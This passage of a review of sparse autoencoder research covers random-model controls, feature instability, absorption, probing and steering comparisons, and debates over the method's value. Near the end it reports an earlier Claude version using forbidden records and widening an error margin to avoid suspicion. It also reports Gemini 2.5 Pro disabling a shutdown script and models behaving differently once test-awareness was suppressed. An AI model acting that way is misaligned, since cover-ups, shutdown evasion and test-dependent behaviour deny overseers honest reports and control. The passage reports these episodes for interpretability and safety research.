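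The best handicapped dictionaries came close to the full ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, where a language model uses a latent's description to predict which texts activate it. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as the topic of a news story, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. They scored slightly higher than the full dictionaries, 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing facts. In that test, researchers swap some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

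However, "barely trained" understates how much the soft-frozen version can learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it was originally perpendicular to. Dictionaries with completely random decoder directions did clearly worse on some tests. In one comparison they explained 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the full version. On fact editing they scored about 0.6.

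In one setting, fully random decoder directions matched a trained dictionary on probing, with both scoring 0.70. This is possible because probing depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder could still learn. Even a random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given topic by luck.

One could object that these results test the scores more than the method. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and call their findings a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from those with frozen random directions. Shi and colleagues cite work by Makelov and others that uses sentences such as one in which Alice gives Bob a snack. The task is to change the model's answer by editing only a few latents, and the random dictionaries did markedly worse at it than the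 trained ones.

Much of the case that dictionaries contain a model's features rested on reconstruction and interpretability scores, and the objection makes those scores much weaker evidence. It would still be wrong to conclude that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

Another control randomizes the language model rather than the autoencoder. Anthropic tried this on its one-layer model in 2023. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated it on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread or used the model as it was before training, then trained TopK autoencoders on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each sampled latent and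 then judged whether highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. When a further control gave each occurrence of a token, such as "file", a new random vector, scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the interpretable latents in a random network come from the text itself. Text is made of discrete, mostly rare tokens, and a random layer still turns identical inputs into identical outputs, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "file" without the model having learned anything about files.

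Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they looked at which tokens activated each latent. In random models, most latents fired on only one token or a few. In trained models, latents fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. The study was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The evidence supports the new title, which attributes the problem to the metrics.

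The gap between trained and random models can be very large where the right answers are known. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and others of a transformer trained on chess moves. The researchers reconstructed the board using latents that reliably indicated what stood on a square, with a score of 0.85 in the trained model and 0.01 in a random one. Linear probes scored 0.98 in the trained model, so the dictionaries had found real information about the board but not all of it.

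### The same data, a different list

If sparse autoencoders find features that already exist in a model, two training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired latents across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

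The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Some unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its nearest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10.

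Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Each run may instead find part of a longer list, first the common features and then a selection of rare ones that differs between runs. This would explain why the latents that fired most often tended to appear in every run, and why larger dictionaries overlapped less. It fits less well with the orphans that fired frequently.

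The amount of disagreement also depends on the kind of autoencoder. Leask and colleagues, using smaller dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2, found that 94% of latents had a close match in a second run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, then compared several designs.

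| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The older L1 design gives the most reproducible latents but reconstructs less accurately with the same number of active latents. Some of the gains from years of work on reducing error at a given sparsity may therefore have come with less reproducible dictionaries, although JumpReLU loses less reproducibility than TopK. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

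Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged the model much more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings of words 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones. Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a randomized one, which the interpretability scores could not. The share of stable latents collapsed when the researchers trained autoencoders on the randomized model.

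They also offer an explanation for the instability. Suppose 20 features lie in one plane. When several are active, the result is a point in the plane, and many different sets of directions could account for it. One run may find one set and the next run another, though both have found the plane. The researchers tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were spread out and 20 shared a plane. Training recovered the spread-out features in nearly every run, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

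In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different runs filled much the same region of activation space. This is the best reply so far to the seed results, because it means the runs differ partly in how they divide up something they have both found. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way. The shared region is also large. By their measure, its effective size is 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Sharing a region that large is much weaker agreement than sharing a plane, and it doesn't provide a list of features.

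### Larger dictionaries and "blue square"

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that a small dictionary would be a coarse summary of a larger one. To check, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, so they had to replace existing latents. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the latents with missing information reduced the squared error by about 10%.

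Some of the replacements each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues think these are combinations that the sparsity penalty favors, like the earlier example of "the in physics". A large dictionary may have a latent for "blue square" even if the model represents only individual colors and shapes.

They then trained a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary. With about four latents active per direction, it explained 55% of their variance. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into latents for scientist, Germany and famous person, among others.

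So these latents are not atomic, but the test doesn't show whether the model works with the latents themselves or with the parts they split into. GPT-2 might well have a direction for Einstein that happens to lie near its directions for scientists and Germany. The meta-SAE was trained only on the dictionary's weights, so the test didn't measure how the model uses these directions.

A result by Makelov and others, which Shi and colleagues also report, is harder to explain away. On data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents got a better combined score for error and sparsity than the best dictionary with two. The training objective therefore favored splitting the clouds even though they had no finer structure.

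### "Starts with S", except for "short"

In a different failure, a latent seems to track a feature but doesn't activate on some inputs that have it. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a unit vector s and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit vector w. The word "snake" then gives the activation vector s, and "short" gives s + w. An autoencoder with two latents can represent these words in two ways.

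| | Latents on "snake" | Latents on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions s and w | S: 1, short: 0 | S: 1, short: 1 | 2 |
| Decoder directions s and (s + w)/√2 | S: 1, short: 0 | S: 0, short: 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both arrangements reconstruct both words perfectly, but the one in the bottom row has the lower penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. The S latent is inactive on "short" if it reads the vector along s − w, which gives 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The "short" latent has absorbed the fact that the word starts with S.

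The S latent still fires only on words starting with S, so its browser page doesn't show the gap. Absorption needs only a specific feature that never appears without the general one. Superposition doesn't cause it here, because the two directions are perpendicular and there is room for both.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent tracked words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for S relative to the other letters by more than 6 logits, a factor of about 400 in relative probability. Zeroing any other latent changed the score by less than 0.5. When they removed only the part of the "short" latent that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, the effect disappeared,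 which is direct evidence that this part was responsible.

It is less certain how common absorption is. In a larger survey of dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measurement depends on hand-picked thresholds, and the survey covered only first letters, which were chosen because a computer can check them.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations without the rest, then a larger group, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the first group contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, failing to fire the S latent on "short" now increases that group's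 squared error from 1 to 2.

In a toy model with a hierarchy of general and specific features, the ordinary autoencoder's general latent did not fire whenever a specific one did, a failure called absorption. The nested version avoided this. Shi and colleagues report that, on a benchmark for language models, absorption got worse as dictionary size increased in every design except the nested one.

Nesting does fix one fault, but it also builds a hierarchy into the dictionary whether or not the model has one. The nested design recovered only 7–9% of the features in the uneven synthetic data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same latents from one run to the next.

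### The unexplained part of the activations

A dictionary's reconstruction x̂ differs from the activation vector x no matter which latents the dictionary finds. Researchers call the difference, x − x̂, dark matter. In Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, it made up as much as 35% of the variance.

Larger dictionaries shrink it, but perhaps not to zero. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a formula to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where D is the number of latents:

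unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. The floor of 18.6% is extrapolated well beyond any dictionary measured, so it doesn't prove that some part is unreachable. There is better evidence that progress is slow across the sizes people actually train.

A linear formula can predict part of the error from x. For example, if a dictionary returned every vector 10% too short, the error would be exactly a tenth of the vector. Engels and colleagues fitted the best such formula to real errors. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation, averaged over the coordinates, and did worse for larger dictionaries. The part it couldn't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. New autoencoders trained on that part alone reconstructed it less accurately and had less interpretable latents than those trained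 on the predictable part.

The error could include rare features without a latent, curves that need many latents to cover them, or dense structure that is active on nearly every input and so never worth its sparsity penalty. The autoencoder's own mistakes also contribute, and no one has cleanly separated these sources. Leaving out either part of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the error is not just noise.

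Reconstruction error also appears in explanations of what models do. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work used transcoders to imitate the MLP layers and added the remaining error back as extra nodes so that the traced model would produce the same output as the original. Shi and colleagues report that, in an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence from input to output ran through those error nodes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

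## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods, 2025 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder might be useful even if its list of features is incomplete. In 2025, several groups tested this by comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on the same tasks, mostly using Google's Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope dictionaries. The simpler methods usually did better when the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for, while the autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had thought to label.

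### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

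Researchers expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar examples. A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

The linear probe instead generalized better. The team scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted it almost perfectly but scored lower than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

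Some algebra helps to explain this. Apart from a constant, an autoencoder's reconstruction is x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each f is a latent's activation and each d its direction. Reading x̂ along a probe's direction w gives

w·x̂ = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

A linear probe weighs evidence from every active latent, while a 20-latent probe uses only 20. If harmful intent shows up as hundreds of weak clues, the linear probe should do better even when the dictionary is perfect. Smith and colleagues considered this possibility, as well as the possibility that their dictionaries lacked the right latents or included latents for accidental patterns. Information lost in reconstruction was part of the problem. On unfamiliar data, probes trained on the reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations.

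Because of this result and similar findings elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. The team wrote that this result alone would not have changed its plans.

### One hundred and thirteen datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of those findings in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling which headlines had run on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

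Kantamneni and colleagues imitated the choice a working researcher faces. They started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks, picked whichever did best on validation data, and measured its performance on separate test data. They then added probes built on 16 or 128 autoencoder latents to the options and repeated the process. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

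With plenty of balanced data, the validation step picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. That was no surprise, so the researchers also tried four harder conditions in which a few meaningful latents might help:

- **Little data:** 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** 19 mixtures, in which 5% to 95% of the examples were positive.
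- **Wrong labels:** 11 levels of error, with up to half the labels corrupted.
- **Changed data:** eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the tests. On the changed data, they often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to spot the phrase "living room". A single latent, whose label "mentions of living rooms" does not specify a language, scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

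### Promising results that disappeared

Kantamneni and colleagues got several encouraging results before reaching this conclusion, but most disappeared when they improved the comparison methods. The clearest case began with a 2024 Anthropic report that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations at the last token. Their autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets with the last-token method and on 19.6% with Anthropic's.

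But the autoencoder probes could now use the whole text, while the ordinary probes used only one token. Anthropic had given its ordinary probes the highest value of each coordinate, which is a poor summary because the residual stream's coordinates have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a linear probe that learns which tokens to use. The autoencoders' win rate then fell to 8.7%, because much of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

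The researchers also used latents to find faults in datasets, with a similar result. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, the most useful latents included one that fired mainly on periods. The AI texts tended to end in a period and the human ones in a space, so a detector could score well without learning anything about style. The researchers later found the same fault without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

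In a well-known grammar dataset, a sparse autoencoder latent for ungrammatical text often fired on sentences labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse where the labels were right. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabeled sentences.

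These negative results are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and both studies used Gemma Scope. The two researchers had helped build Gemma Scope, so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation, but it is unclear how far the findings apply to other models and dictionaries.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents are good for changing a model's behavior, as Anthropic had done with a Golden Gate Bridge latent. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods received 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

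To test steering, the researchers gave the model everyday instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. In one example from a later study, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about drinking. It got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. In another, a model steered towards China answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero.

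| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
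| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Asking the model to mention the concept was the most effective way to steer it. The difference between average activations, the simple alternative that Templeton and colleagues had tried on seven latents, also steered better than sparse autoencoder latents. Linear probes were excellent at detecting concepts but steered worse than the latents, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily make the model express it.

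The table also suggests that bad labels caused much of the latents' poor detection performance. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using the training examples instead of the labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did almost as well, so the test can't have required much understanding. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract meanings, and that this partly explains the poor results.

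Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on that point in "Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They labeled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". If a latent fired often in posts with a certain tag and rarely in others, it got that tag as its label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, selected partly by estimating how strongly each latent affects the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one.

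With labels from several of the forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting, and the method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked the most promising latents from a dictionary of about 131,000. Their selected latents steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia labels, so choosing good latents accounts for some of the improvement. The study shows that a dictionary contains latents that steer well, but it gives less reason to expect one for any particular concept a user might need.

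### Whether better reconstruction helps

For years, researchers had judged new autoencoder designs mainly by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether that measure predicts anything useful. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, including how well they isolate concepts and remove unwanted knowledge. They point out that reconstruction alone can't be enough, because an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active latent but explain nothing.

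The nested Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs, yet came first on five of the eight measures at the usual sparsities. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores, but in most designs they also worsened absorption and made it harder to remove one concept without affecting others. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probing improved slightly across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, though by too little to rule out chance.

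A year later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reported serious problems with some of these measures. Two of them measure how a classifier changes when the latents most closely tied to a concept are deleted. With 500 latents deleted, both scores got worse as the autoencoder trained for longer, which would imply that training does harm. Both measures had contributed to the Matryoshka design's lead.

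Other scores were noisy. In the original probing test, which used five datasets, scores for two dictionaries had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets reduced that threshold to 0.004. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of the seven measured reconstruction.

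*SAEBench* shows that lower reconstruction error is poor evidence of a more useful dictionary. It doesn't rule out a benefit from better reconstruction, because noisy task scores could hide one.

### Looking for something nobody has labeled

All of these comparisons began with a named property or concept. That suits a linear probe, which only works for a property somebody has already thought of. A dictionary provides thousands of candidate features without any labels, and researchers can inspect the ones that stand out.

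Smith and colleagues reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, but an autoencoder helped them find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and cleaned up the data. They doubted that they would have found the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read the examples by hand. The linear probe's nearly perfect score was partly due to the cleaned data, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed.

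Success in discovery is harder to score than success in detection. The test should be whether a dictionary helps people find true and useful things that they would otherwise have missed or found later. Applying this test needs care because, in Kantamneni and colleagues' experience, a simpler method often finds the same thing once someone knows it is there. However, latents can separate several patterns in the same data, while a single probe gives one overall direction.

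*Position* (2025) makes the same distinction, recommending that researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this idea to chatbots by describing their texts by active latents and turning the differences into hypotheses, such as that one model's answers more often end with a polite offer of further help. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines such hypotheses with statistical tests designed for testing many at once. These are needed because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 10,000 latents, would produce about 500 false discoveries even if the two sets of texts did not differ.

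Matching whole texts also needs no property chosen in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) used Gemma 2 9B to find the same mathematical theorem in different formal languages. The method compares the latents active on each statement and gives rare latents more weight. Under the usual formula for such weights, a latent that fires on one statement in a thousand gets ten times the weight of one that fires on half of them.

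The method beat every alternative at matching Lean 4 theorems to theorems in two other languages, at every layer and dictionary size tested. Without the rarity weights, the latents did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons. Even with the weights, a random dictionary did worse than the raw activations on every task, so the learned directions mattered. By contrast, partly random dictionaries had done nearly as well as trained ones on the interpretability scores.

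### Tracing and auditing Claude

Explaining how a model reaches an answer is another open-ended task. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 attempted it with transcoders, which imitate the model's MLP layers. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Latents for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latent, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

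The rhyme experiment is an intervention, and Shi and colleagues consider interventions much stronger evidence of how a network computes something than successful probes. A probe would also have been little help at first, because nobody had planned to look for early rhymes.

By 2026, latents were being used in safety testing. In April, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the card, an automated system checked samples of the model's training transcripts for latents related to deception, cheating and distress.

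The card describes an episode in which an earlier version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records. Its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted that answer and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to the researchers that the search was an accident, though this is only weak evidence. Latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion did so as the model chose the margin. The model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which is evidence of a cover-up even without the latents.

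Anthropic then steered a latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model was searching for login credentials. Turning the latent down made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other situations, turning it up moderately increased the bad behavior, and turning it up further made the model mostly refuse. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky idea and the sense that it is wrong.

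A 2026 guide on Astral Codex Ten gives a simpler version, in which blocking latents for security risks and unsafe code made the model more aggressive because it could no longer think "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". In the credential example, blocking the latent had the opposite effect. In a different experiment, on an earlier version of the model, Anthropic suppressed directions related to the model's awareness that it was being tested, and the model did become modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. The researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they found those directions using differences between average activations rather than a sparse autoencoder.

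Latents were less helpful when Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehavior had become more common during the later stages of training. The researchers found no clear relationship between how much a latent's activity had changed and its effect on behavior. In some cases, they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

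## Whether the field invested too much in sparse autoencoders

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, Smith and colleagues also speculated that the field as a whole was "somewhat over invested" in them. They thought the field's large investment was "most justified" by the hope that the method would transform the rest of interpretability, which now seemed less likely. They did not think the method was useless or that everyone should stop working on it.

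Even if the work on sparse autoencoders fails, the field may have been right to invest as much as it did. Suppose the work costs $5 million and success would be worth $100 million. A 10% chance of success would justify starting, because the expected gain is $10 million. If later evidence lowered the chance to 2%, the expected gain would be only $2 million, and continuing would be a mistake. So people can disagree about whether the investment was a mistake in 2023, whether it went on too long, and whether persuasive explanations of superposition contributed to either mistake.

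### The bet in 2023

Researchers had good reasons to try dictionary learning in late 2023. Autoencoders had recovered features planted in synthetic data, their latents were easier to interpret than neurons, and Anthropic's attempts to train models without superposition had failed. Superposition also looked like the main obstacle to interpretability. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have called it the most important open problem. Dictionary learning also took little compute, at least on small models.

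Doubts about usefulness were already public. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a critic recalled giving a talk on the subject and being asked "what's the point of doing this?" In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a skeptic considered dictionary learning a good sign but thought the field still explained too little of what models do to be close to useful. Conjecture had warned in 2022 that solving superposition probably wouldn't solve interpretability. But nobody had yet compared dictionaries with simpler methods on a practical task in a large model, so the doubts were hard to confirm or dismiss. The investment looks reasonable for the few groups involved at that point.

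Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the whole approach and would presumably consider the investment a mistake whenever it was made. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behavior of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph about a billionth of that size. If someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

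They also list earlier methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. One was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. Researchers found in 2020 that some of these maps barely changed when they randomized layers of the network. Similarly, the interpretability scores of dictionaries later did not distinguish trained models from random ones.

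The size of models is a strong argument against finding a complete explanation that a person could hold in mind. It is a weaker argument against explaining one behavior at a time, which doesn't require describing the whole model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts responds to similar doubts by pointing out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This supports trying to understand networks, but it doesn't favor sparse autoencoders over other methods.

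Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. A researcher starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it. A latent's direction is also such a pattern, so the main difference is whether the researcher or the training procedure chooses the concept. The 2025 comparisons support their recommendation when the concept is known in advance, since simple probes and steering vectors usually outperformed sparse autoencoders in them.

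### Whether it went on too long

The evidence of a mistake is stronger for 2024. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, had listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might achieve, with a probability for each. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out in May, and Casper judged that it had achieved three of them (*EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, 2024). The probabilities implied about 3.7 achievements, and the paper scored −0.74 under Casper's scoring rule, which is equivalent to subtracting the expected number of achievements from the actual number.

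The shortfall was small but included important items, such as finding and removing a harmful behavior as well as competing methods could. Casper praised the experiments but complained that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples without comparing its method with others.

DeepMind's team later said much the same about its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" while studying sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. They had hoped that a dictionary might make any activation vector readable, but in the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, they learned little about whether it could. Their new designs reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but they did not know how low the error had to be, or what a dictionary with lower error would let them do.

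A day after publishing that post, Nanda told an audience in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had been working with "pretty mediocre metrics". The team made progress when it began asking what it could do with the technique.

Researchers could have run DeepMind's test on harmful requests sooner, since it needed only labelled examples and ordinary linear probes. DeepMind reported it ten months after Casper's criticism. An earlier test would probably have given much the same result, because Kantamneni's group found that newer autoencoder designs barely improved probing. Researchers in early 2024 might still have blamed a bad result on immature dictionaries, and Smith and colleagues admit that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. But even a bad result would have given them something more useful to improve than the reconstruction curve.

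Sparse autoencoders also fell short of the team's expectations in a later case, which involved steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behavior in the model, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that vector as the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues write that in 2024 they would "certainly" have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier, but the autoencoders did not beat the simple vector.

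### The pragmatic programme and its critics

DeepMind's team responded by changing how it chooses projects. The researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as detecting hidden aims. They then pick a task they can score on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try the easiest methods first and often give themselves two weeks to find signs that an idea works.

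Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They didn't need a dictionary or any other access to the model's activations.

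Critics think this approach gives up too much. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that requiring researchers to match simple baselines selects for work that scores well rather than work that explains the model. Nanda and colleagues concede some of this. They disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research the field needs, and find it hard to tell whether too many people are pursuing complete reverse engineering.

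Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 study of autoencoders for GPT-4, defended the more ambitious aim a few days later. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects knowledge of why a safety method works to last longer as AI changes, and thinks research should include risky projects with large potential benefits.

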